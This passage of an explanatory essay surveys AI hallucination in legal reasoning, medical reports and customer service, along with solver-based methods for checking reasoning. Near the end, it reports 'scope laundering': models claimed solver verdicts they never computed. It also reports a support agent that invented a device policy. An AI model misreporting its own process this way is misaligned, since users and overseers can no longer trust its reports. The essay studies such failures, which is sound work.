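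Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, tested how well AI agents do this in Chinese law. An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps and can call tools, such as a search engine for statutes. The test has 3,414 problems and a list of 27 types of error, several of which have close counterparts in logic problems:

| Type of error | Example | Counterpart in a logic problem |
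|---|---|---|
| Fact fabrication | stating that a couple divorced by agreement, which the problem never mentions | invented fact |
| Element misstatement | adding "fault" to the conditions of a legal rule that does not require it | invented rule |
| Source fabrication | citing Article 1300 of the Civil Code, which has only 1,260 articles | invented rule with a false citation |
| Party confusion | swapping Party A and Party B | entity confusion |
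| Element–fact mismatch | treating a party as unaware of something, although the problem states that the party knew | contradicted fact |

A language model judged each agent's full record of work against a checklist for that problem. Another model drafted the checklists, and legal experts revised them. The table covers five general models in ReAct, a framework in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, and LRAS-Qwen3-14B, a specialised legal agent with its own workflow. "Legal errors" include errors about the facts of the case, and "process errors" are failures of planning, logic, memory or tool use.

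| Model | Responses with any error | With a legal error | With a process error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0% | 87.9% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.9% | 90.3% | 60.1% |
| LRAS-Qwen3-14B | 91.1% | 90.9% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.3% | 87.7% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 91.6% | 87.5% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 95.7% | 94.4% | 82.3% |

These rates are much higher than one should expect in everyday legal work. Among questions with a fixed answer, Zhou and colleagues kept only those that six other models had each failed on all four attempts. The models in the table are also older than the leading models of late 2026.

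Looking for 19 types of legal error raises the rates too, because a response counts as flawed if the judge finds any one of them. If the judge wrongly reported each type in 2% of faultless responses, independently of the others, it would flag about 32% of those responses (1 − 0.98¹⁹). Zhou and colleagues found that the judge agreed with human experts on 86.9% of decisions, but they don't break down the disagreements into missed errors and false alarms.

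The overall rates also combine inventions with other failures, such as leaving out an important fact or giving the wrong deadline for an appeal, so they don't show how often an agent invented a fact or confused two parties.

The agents' correct answers are more informative about their reasoning. On questions with a fixed answer, an average of 68% of correct responses contained at least one legal error. This share ranged from 61% for GPT-5.4 in ReAct to 78% for Qwen3.5-9B in LawThinker, a framework with a separate stage for verifying statutes and their relevance. The share with process errors varied much more, from 7% to 85%.

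Better process checking did not necessarily reduce legal errors. GPT-5.4 made process errors in 46.2% of its responses with LawThinker and 60.1% with ReAct, but its rate of legal errors barely changed (90.0% with LawThinker and 90.3% with ReAct). The Qwen models made process errors more often with LawThinker than with ReAct.

*LexAgentHallu* also provides some evidence that errors share causes. Zhou and colleagues measured lift, which is how often two types of error occur together divided by how often they would if they were independent, so a lift of 1 means no association. Wrong deadlines and wrong routes of appeal had a lift of 2.82. The highest reported lift was 7.07, for misjudging the rank of a legal source and mixing up competing legal doctrines. The researchers conclude that such pairs come from a common failure.

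But some of this association could arise without a shared cause, because certain errors are possible only in certain problems. Suppose two types of error can occur only in the 40% of problems that involve court procedure, and that they are independent within those problems. If each occurs in half of them, each appears in 20% of all responses, and the two appear together in 10%. Independence across all responses would predict 4%, so the lift is 10/4, or 2.5. To isolate shared causes, researchers would have to calculate the lift using only problems where both errors are possible.

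Nobody acted on the agents' answers, so the study measures errors and not harm. The evidence of harm comes mainly from court cases.

### From wrong answers to fake cases

The best-known early measurement is *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked four models direct questions about randomly selected US federal cases. Hallucination rates ranged from 58% for ChatGPT 4 to 88% for Llama 2. The models did better on prominent cases. They often accepted false legal assumptions in a question.

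That study tested recall without a source, which is a different task from applying a given rule to given facts. Legal research tools now usually retrieve documents before answering. Retrieval helps, but a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), still found hallucination rates of 17–33% in such tools.

In 2023, a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since built a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal dealt with AI-generated falsehoods. It contained 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).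 Most involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026).

The problem may have peaked. When Robert's article was written, Charlotin had logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and thinks the total is not very high, all things considered. Some of the decline could be temporary, though, since a court may take months to rule on a faulty filing and he is still adding cases.

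None of these counts is a rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. The database also leaves out errors that no court noticed, and AI may not have caused every error it includes. Law360 Canada found 111 Canadian decisions from January 2024 to 10 March 2026 that flagged nonexistent cases, but courts found or presumed the use of AI in only 82 of them.

### Real cases with invented content

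A fake citation is relatively easy to catch. Hicks describes a free tool that looks up citations among more than 18 million in CourtListener, a collection of court records. But the tool can't check whether a real case supports the claim a brief cites it for, so somebody has to read the case to find out.

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, shows how such an error can survive a correction. The judge set out the events in a July 2026 order, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026):

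1. On 22 January, the plaintiffs filed a brief that their lawyer had revised with a generative AI tool.
2. On 27 January, the defendants' lawyers pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions.
3. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had not verified the citations and filed a corrected brief. It removed the quotation marks around the false statements of law but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.
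4. On 29 January, the lawyer insisted that the cited authorities were real and supported his arguments.

One of those authorities was *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real decision from 2002. The corrected brief still cited it for the principle that people who manage an entity on others' behalf nearly always have a financial stake in its success. As the judge noted, *Perconti* does not contain this principle. It concerns the use of company funds for personal benefit. The brief attached an invented rule to a real case, as a model does when it attributes a lemma to a paper that doesn't contain it.

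Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that in November the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations. The court did not penalize the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The plaintiffs had already won the fee dispute in February, so the invented principle doesn't seem to have made them lose the case.

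The plaintiffs' own review missed errors twice in this case, and the opposing side caught them both times. Courts increasingly expect lawyers to catch AI-generated errors in their opponents' filings. According to the ABA Journal, judges in at least two cases refused to award legal fees or grant relief to lawyers who had not reported them.

A brief can also state a real rule correctly and then misapply it. For example, it might explain that a person must have acted in good faith and then treat someone who knew the truth as meeting that condition. Looking up the citation or reading the cited case won't reveal this error, because the mistake is in how the brief applies the rule to the client's facts. The reader has to compare the argument with the evidence. Charlotin's database has labels for fabricated, falsely quoted and misrepresented authorities, but it wasn't designed to count cases where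 a real rule is misapplied. Lawyers misapplied rules long before AI, so a court would often have no reason to suspect a model.

### Who pays for legal errors

The harm often, but not always, falls on the person who used the AI. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an Illinois case in which a brief misrepresented the law fourteen times. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $10,000 and the law firm $49,500 towards the other side's legal fees.

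People who represent themselves in court often get only a warning, but some lose part of their case. In an Iowa appeal listed in Charlotin's database, the court treated a litigant's arguments as abandoned because she cited no valid authority for them.

Some errors reach the decision itself. According to the database, the Supreme Court of Georgia cancelled a trial court's order in a case where both the prosecutor and the judge had relied on fabricated or misrepresented authorities. It sent the case back and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist. In cases like these, the parties have to repeat part of the proceedings even if neither used AI.

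These documented cases can't show how often such harm happens. If nobody notices an invented rule, the losing party may never learn why they lost.

### Merged terms in medicine

In May 2024, Google researchers published a paper on Med-Gemini, a healthcare model that could interpret medical scans. In one example, its report on a brain scan mentioned an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". An infarct is an area of tissue that has died from lack of blood. The human body has no basilar ganglia, as Futurism's *Heads, Shoulders, Knees, and Basilar Ganglia* explains.

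The term seems to merge two real ones. The basal ganglia are groups of nerve cells deep in the brain that help control movement, while the basilar artery supplies blood to the brainstem. OECD's *Google's Med-Gemini AI Hallucinates Nonexistent Brain Structure in Medical Paper* (2025) reports that the paper's authors and reviewers initially missed the error. A neurologist, Bryan Moore, drew attention to it more than a year later. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1164* adds that the term reportedly also appeared in a Google blog post, which the company first edited without comment. Google later called the error a typo.

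It is unclear whether the model confused two parts of the brain. It may have correctly identified damage to the basal ganglia but used the wrong word, perhaps because reports in its training data contained the same mistake. Researchers could investigate by running the model on scans that show damage in only one of the two places. If it described the location correctly but used the wrong name, it would have made only a wording error. If it also described the symptoms or treatment of the other condition, it would have confused the conditions themselves.

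This error was in a demonstration, so the main harm was that Google lost some credibility. In a hospital, a similar error could harm a patient. A specialist could at least notice a merged term like "basilar ganglia", because no such structure exists. Swapping one real term for another would be more dangerous, since the report would look normal and a reader could detect the error only by checking the scan.

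A single case doesn't show how often medical models confuse similar terms. Researchers could measure this by giving a model patient records that mention two drugs with similar names, such as hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure. They could then count how often the model attributes one drug's dose or purpose to the other. As with Erin and Eric, replacing one of the drugs with a drug whose name is not similar would show whether the similar names caused the confusion.

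### Invented rules in customer service

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on a refund rule that did not exist. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price, travel, and apply for the discount within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel.

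Written as a derivation, the advice looks like this:

| | Chatbot's version | Actual policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | anyone who applies within 90 days of the ticket's issue can get the discount, even after travelling | nobody can get the discount by applying after travelling |
| Fact | Moffatt travelled and then applied within 90 days | the same |
| Conclusion | he can get the discount | he can't get the discount |

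Both conclusions follow from their rules, so nobody could have found the error by checking the logic alone. The correct rule was on another page of the website, which the chatbot's answer linked to.

Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. It also suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

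The customer therefore paid at first, and the airline paid after the ruling. No internal review caught the error before Moffatt relied on it, and it came to light only when he asked for the money. The case is weak evidence about language models because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked. The chatbot may have been an older system that returned an outdated or badly written answer.

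A later incident more clearly involved an invented rule, though it did not lead to a ruling like Moffatt's. In April 2025, Cursor, an AI programming tool, logged some users out when they switched computers. When one of them wrote to customer support, an AI agent replied that a new policy limited each subscription to one device, but no such policy existed. Users complained online, and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions, until one of the company's founders corrected the mistake and apologised.

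The agent's false answer explained the fault the user had described, much as an invented edge can complete a path in a graph. A reply such as "I don't know why this is happening" would have been less satisfying but accurate. The error lost the company customers and trust, and users caught it by comparing their experiences. Neither incident shows how often such errors occur, and any count based on complaints would miss the customers who accepted a false rule and never asked again.

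## Can invented steps be caught or prevented?

In the cases above, outsiders found most of the errors, sometimes after somebody had relied on them. The easiest way to find errors earlier is to ask a model to check the reasoning. Stricter methods hand some or all of the logic to a symbolic solver, a conventional program that draws conclusions from formulas using fixed rules.

### Asking a model to check the reasoning

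In an early test of self-checking, GPT-4 invented facts while looking for mistakes. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, gave it 100 small graphs, each with five proposed colourings, and asked it to confirm each correct colouring or name the edges whose two ends had the same colour. It rejected 113 of the 118 correct colourings. Typically, it claimed that an edge joined two vertices of the same colour when none did. The researchers counted 256 responses out of 500 that contained an invented edge, though their counts don't add up exactly.

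GPT-4 accepted only 25 of the 382 incorrect colourings, but this doesn't show that it checked them carefully, because a model that rejected every colouring would have accepted none.

These false alarms made self-correction harmful. GPT-4 coloured 16 of the 100 graphs correctly on its first try. When it criticised its own answers and tried again, for up to 15 rounds, its score fell to 2 because it kept discarding correct colourings. Stechly and colleagues then replaced GPT-4's check with a short program that compares the colours at the two ends of every edge, and the score rose to 38. Detailed feedback from the program helped no more than a message that the answer was wrong. GPT-4 scored 40 when it was asked the original question up to 15 times and the program picked out any correct answer. The improvement therefore came from a reliable check and repeated attempts, not from the criticism.

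GPT-4 is long out of date, but a reasoning model from 2025 also did poorly as a checker. Halder, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *RiddleBench*, gave QwQ-32B flawed solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to puzzles about seating plans, family relations and similar topics. QwQ marked 44.1% as flawed, accepted 45.2%, and reached its length limit on the rest. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 had misread a clue about where Anu was sitting. QwQ described the reasoning as a logical step-by-step deduction and didn't solve the puzzle independently. When the researchers asked QwQ to recheck flawed solutions it had accepted, it changed its verdict only 4.4% of the time.

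QwQ recognised even fewer of its own flawed solutions (17.3%). Halder and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards its own reasoning. But QwQ's errors all come from puzzles it had failed to solve, whereas it may have been able to solve many of the puzzles that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong. A fairer comparison would use puzzles that both models had failed to solve. The experiment also tested only one checker, and it included no sound solutions, so it doesn't show how often QwQ would have judged a sound solution to be flawed.

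A checker's own knowledge can also cause it to miss errors. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 to find every statement in a summary that the source text did not support. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found about two-thirds of the errors, and about a third of its reports were false alarms. The errors each model missed were most often true statements absent from the source. For example, the source might describe a Japanese spacecraft landing on an unnamed asteroid, and the summary might correctly identify it as Ryugu.

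The researchers then replaced true additions that had escaped detection with similar but false ones, such as the name of a different city. The checker caught 88.1% of the false additions. Rechecking the unchanged summaries might also have caught a few of the true ones, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The study used summaries, but if its result also holds for derivations, a checker would be more likely to miss the invented rule "whales are mammals" than "whales are reptiles", although neither is supported. This problem would not arise with "Erin is kind", because background knowledge can't show whether that is true.

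### Restricting the model to the given premises

Another approach limits the text a model is given when it draws a conclusion. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) splits each step into two prompts. In the first, the model selects statements from the problem that look useful. In the second, it receives only those statements and writes what follows from them. The system adds the new conclusion to the available statements and repeats. Across ten logic tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters using this method outperformed one with 280 billion that answered without it.

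In the problem about Erin and Eric, the model might first select "Erin is young" and "anyone young is quiet", and conclude that Erin is quiet. It might then combine this conclusion with "anyone kind and quiet is trusted". Because the premise about Eric is no longer in view, the model is less likely to attribute his kindness to Erin. If the model selects statements by number instead of writing them out, it can't invent one at that stage.

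The model can still make a mistake in the second prompt. It may overlook the condition that Erin must be kind, or assume without support that she is, and write "Erin is trusted". The system then treats this statement as established in every later step. The model may also select the wrong statement, for example by picking "Eric is kind" as relevant to Erin. Correcting such errors by shifting the model's internal state has so far worked only partially and in small models.

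### Tracing each step to its source

Selection-Inference relies on the model to judge what follows, but a solver can check this. MATP compares each finished step with the original premises. VeriCoT, by Feng and colleagues, also lists the premises each step needs and where they come from.

In their example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. According to a document, a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies for benefits, and the question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023.

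| Step in the derivation | Premise it needs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | the same statement | the question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth | common sense |
| A child of 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies | a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | the document |
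| Charlie qualifies | nothing new | earlier steps |

A language model translates each step into a formula for the Z3 solver and proposes premises for any step that Z3 can't settle from what came before. If the document had no rule about children under 21, the third step would count as ungrounded.

Feng and colleagues write that a wrong step such as "Charlie is at most 15" would contradict the premises. Under the formulas they give, the step would only be ungrounded, because a person who is at most 18 may also be at most 15.

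They tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ProofWriter, BioASQ (medical questions) and SARA (tax law). The last column below follows from their figures:

| Test set | Derivations that passed | Right answers, all derivations | Right answers, passed | Right answers, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |

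On ProofWriter, passing the check was a good sign that the answer was right. On the other two datasets, most derivations failed, but they reached the right answer almost as often as derivations overall, so a failed check was little reason to distrust the answer. Some of the failed derivations probably did contain bad steps, since a derivation can reach the right answer despite them.

The most common reason for failure was an ungrounded step. When the researchers showed Claude the failed checks and asked it to revise its reasoning, the pass rate rose on every set, reaching about 60% on ProofWriter, but accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on each set.

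VeriCoT's weak point is that a language model supplies both the formulas and the missing premises. The solver would find no support for "Erin is kind", but if the language model then proposed "quiet people are kind" as common sense, the solver would confirm that the step follows. A reader could spot the invented rule in the list of premises, but the only automatic safeguard is a judge that is itself a language model.

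### Going back when a step fails

VeriCoT checks a derivation only after it is complete, when a bad step may have affected every later step. *LogicTrack* describes a system that checks each step before the model writes the next one. The model must list the statements it uses, any background assumptions, and its conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates these into formulas, and Z3 checks whether the conclusion follows. GPT-4o-mini also judges whether the listed statements come from the premises and whether the assumptions are acceptable.

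The system combines both results into a score. If a step scores too low, the system discards it and prompts the model for a new version, with an explanation of what went wrong. After two failed attempts, it continues with the highest-scoring version, so a bad step can still remain in the reasoning.

The researchers tested seven small or older models on eight test sets. The table shows some of the results with and without the system. "Unverified" is the average share of steps in a derivation that did not pass the check.

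| Test set | Model | Accuracy | Unverified steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% → 79.9% | 37.5% → 23.8% |
| ProofWriter | GPT-5-nano | 100% → 99.5% | 24.6% → 21.5% |
| ProofWriter | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 88.4% → 86.4% | 65.1% → 37.0% |
| FOLIO | GPT-4o-mini | 69.0% → 74.1% | 34.7% → 19.8% |
| FOLIO | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.3% → 77.6% | 75.6% → 27.8% |
| LogiQA (reading passages) | GPT-4o-mini | 61.9% → 54.6% | 46.3% → 16.1% |
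| SARA (tax law) | GPT-4o-mini | 60.3% → 73.2% | 32.6% → 10.8% |
| SARA (tax law) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 77.9% → 77.2% | 55.0% → 68.4% |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 56 combinations of model and test set, fell in 18 and stayed the same in 9. Most of the falls were small, but Llama 3.1 8B had the largest, from 84.9% to 75.3% on a set of science questions. On LogiQA, GPT-4o-mini's steps passed the check much more often but its answers got worse, so reducing the number of unverified steps does not guarantee better answers.

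The same translator and judge guided the system and measured its success, so some of the improvement may come from steps that suit that translator and judge. Having people or a different translator check a sample of the steps would show how much of it does.

Another experiment on SARA tested the two parts of the score separately. With only the judge's check on premises and assumptions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 60% to 71%, but its share of unverified steps also rose, from 33% to 37%. With only the solver's check, accuracy reached 73% and the unverified share fell to 16%. So making a model keep to the given statements can improve its answers without ensuring that its conclusions follow.

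The researchers also tried to train models to catch their own errors without a solver. They used about 6,000 examples, many of which contained a failed step, a marker for going back, and a corrected step. Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy rose from 55% to 68%, compared with 57% when the untrained model used the solver. But its steps apparently did not improve. Averaging the results for each test set shows that 43% of them were unverified after training, compared with 42% before it and 19% with the solver. The gain in accuracy may also partly reflect practice, since the training examples came from the same sources as most of the tests.

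#### Unverified steps and invented steps

A step can fail these checks without being invented. GPT-5-nano answered every PrOntoQA question correctly, but 11% of its steps on that set were unverified. Qwen2.5-7B gave only answers to the science questions, with no steps, and was scored as 100% unverified.

A sound step can fail for several reasons:

- The model leaves a premise off its list. If it concludes that Erin is quiet and cites only "anyone young is quiet", the conclusion doesn't follow from the list, although the problem also states that Erin is young.
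- The translator uses two symbols for one idea, such as "young" in one formula and "youthful" in another.
- The translator writes a formula that the solver can't read.
- The solver can't settle the question with its methods. The system gives undecided steps partial credit for this reason.
- The step relies on background knowledge, such as "a father is a parent", that the checker doesn't accept or the model doesn't state.

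Conversely, if the judge accepts "quiet people are kind" as a background assumption, it will pass a step that depends on this invented rule.

### Letting the solver draw the conclusions

In all the methods so far, the model still does the reasoning. Logic-LM and LINC, both from 2023, use the language model only to translate the premises and the question into formulas. A solver then works out the answer. If the solver can't run the formulas, Logic-LM has the model try to repair them using the error message. LINC has the model translate the problem several times and takes a majority vote among the solver's answers.

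*SymbolLKG* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares Logic-LM's accuracy on five test sets with that of a model using a chain of thought. The figures appear to come from GPT-4. Logic-LM scored 8 to 12 percentage points higher on four of the sets, including ProofWriter (79.7% against 68.1%), but lower on PrOntoQA (83.2% against 98.8%). The model rarely needed help with PrOntoQA's deductions because they are so simple, so translating them for the solver probably added more errors than the solver prevented.

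A solver will not forget a condition or mix up two names. But like Lean, it can't tell whether the formulas it receives mean what the user intended. A correct translation of the problem about Erin and Eric looks like this:

```
young(erin)
kind(eric)
for every x: if young(x), then quiet(x)
for every x: if kind(x) and quiet(x), then trusted(x)
```

Asked whether Erin is trusted, the solver correctly returns "unknown". A small error in the translation can change its answer:

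| Error in the translation | Question | Solver's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| adds "for every x: if quiet(x), then kind(x)" | Is Erin trusted? | yes | unknown |
| writes "kind(erin)" instead of "kind(eric)" | Is Erin trusted? | yes | unknown |
| writes "young(erin1)" in the premises but asks about "erin2" | Is Erin quiet? | unknown | yes |

In the first two rows, the solver's proof is valid, but it starts from an invented rule or from a fact about the wrong person. These errors can be harder to notice than an invention in a chain of thought, because a user may trust the solver and never read the formulas. LINC's majority vote helps if an error appears in only a few of the translations, but not if the model makes it every time.

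In the last row, one person has two names, so the solver treats her as two people and misses a conclusion that follows. In a closed-world problem, where anything unproved counts as false, it would wrongly answer "no". Fan and colleagues reduce this risk by merging variants of a name, such as "The Beatles" and "the band Beatles". But a system that merges entities by name could also combine two different people called Erin.

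*Automated Theorem Provers Help Improve Large Language Model Reasoning* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2024) studied translation errors by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro on PrOntoQA. The models sometimes reversed a rule or got a negation wrong. They also added knowledge of their own, for example by turning "even number" into "integer divisible by 2".

To correct such errors, the researchers checked whether a trusted translation of the same problem entailed each formula. If it didn't, their program tried changes such as reversing the rule, and kept a change only if the trusted translation entailed the result. This reduced errors and improved accuracy. The same check would reject "quiet people are kind", because the premises about Erin and Eric don't entail it. But the trusted translation came from a hand-written program that works only because PrOntoQA's sentences follow fixed patterns, and nobody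 has such a program for ordinary prose.

### Models and solvers on real contracts

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, June 2026) compared models and a solver on sentences from real non-disclosure agreements. The task was to decide whether a sentence from a contract entailed a second statement, contradicted it or did neither ("neutral").

The labels in an existing dataset reflected how people would normally interpret a contract. The researchers relabelled it by strict logic, which changed 109 of the 500 labels in their table (their text gives the total as 400). In 71 cases, "entailment" became "neutral". One contract, for instance, allowed the recipient to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". This does not entail that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state the purpose of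 the disclosure. Even with written guidelines, two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels.

The researchers added variants of some examples, bringing the total to 610, and tested five models in several ways. In one test, the model answered directly. In another, it translated the sentences into formulas and gave a verdict itself. In a third, Z3 computed the verdict from the formulas.

| Model | Direct answer | Model's verdict from formulas | Solver's verdict | Unusable solver programs |
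|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

The models' own verdicts from formulas were more accurate than the solver's in every case. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 48%, about the same as the solver with Qwen's formulas and higher than the solver with DeepSeek's or Llama's. The solver scored poorly partly because some programs were unusable.

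The solver did make fewer of the errors that invention causes. With GPT-OSS, the share of examples that were "neutral" but labeled "entailment" fell from 17.4% for direct answers to 8.2% with the solver. The share fell from 25.9% to 12.6% for Qwen and from 12.1% to 1.1% for DeepSeek, although some of these reductions come from programs that gave no answer. (The published breakdowns for Claude and Llama don't match their overall error rates.) The solver also missed more real entailments. With GPT-OSS's formulas, for example, it missed them in 18.1% of examples, compared with 6.5% for the direct answers. A solver may therefore suit someone who would rather get no conclusion than an unsupported one.

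The translations also contained invented content. One contract sentence required either party to return materials on request, but its translation added rules about permissions and about duties that continue after the agreement ends. The prompt may have encouraged such additions, since the models were instructed to write out assumptions from the legal context.

Wang and colleagues found another error in the models' own verdicts, which they call "scope laundering". The prompt asked each model to classify the example by running the solver. The models sometimes reported "entailment" or "contradiction" without running anything, when the solver's actual result was "neutral". The rate ranged from 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen without the unusable programs. Such a verdict looks like the output of a formal check but comes from the model's informal reasoning. A user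 can avoid being misled by running the solver separately and reading its output.

Wang and colleagues also suggest using a solver to identify missing assumptions. When the verdict is "neutral", the solver could look for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change it, and a lawyer could then accept or reject them. In the problem about Erin, the solver could return "unknown" and add that she would be trusted if she were kind. A person would then decide whether to accept that assumption, instead of a model silently adding it. They leave this idea for future work and have not tested it.
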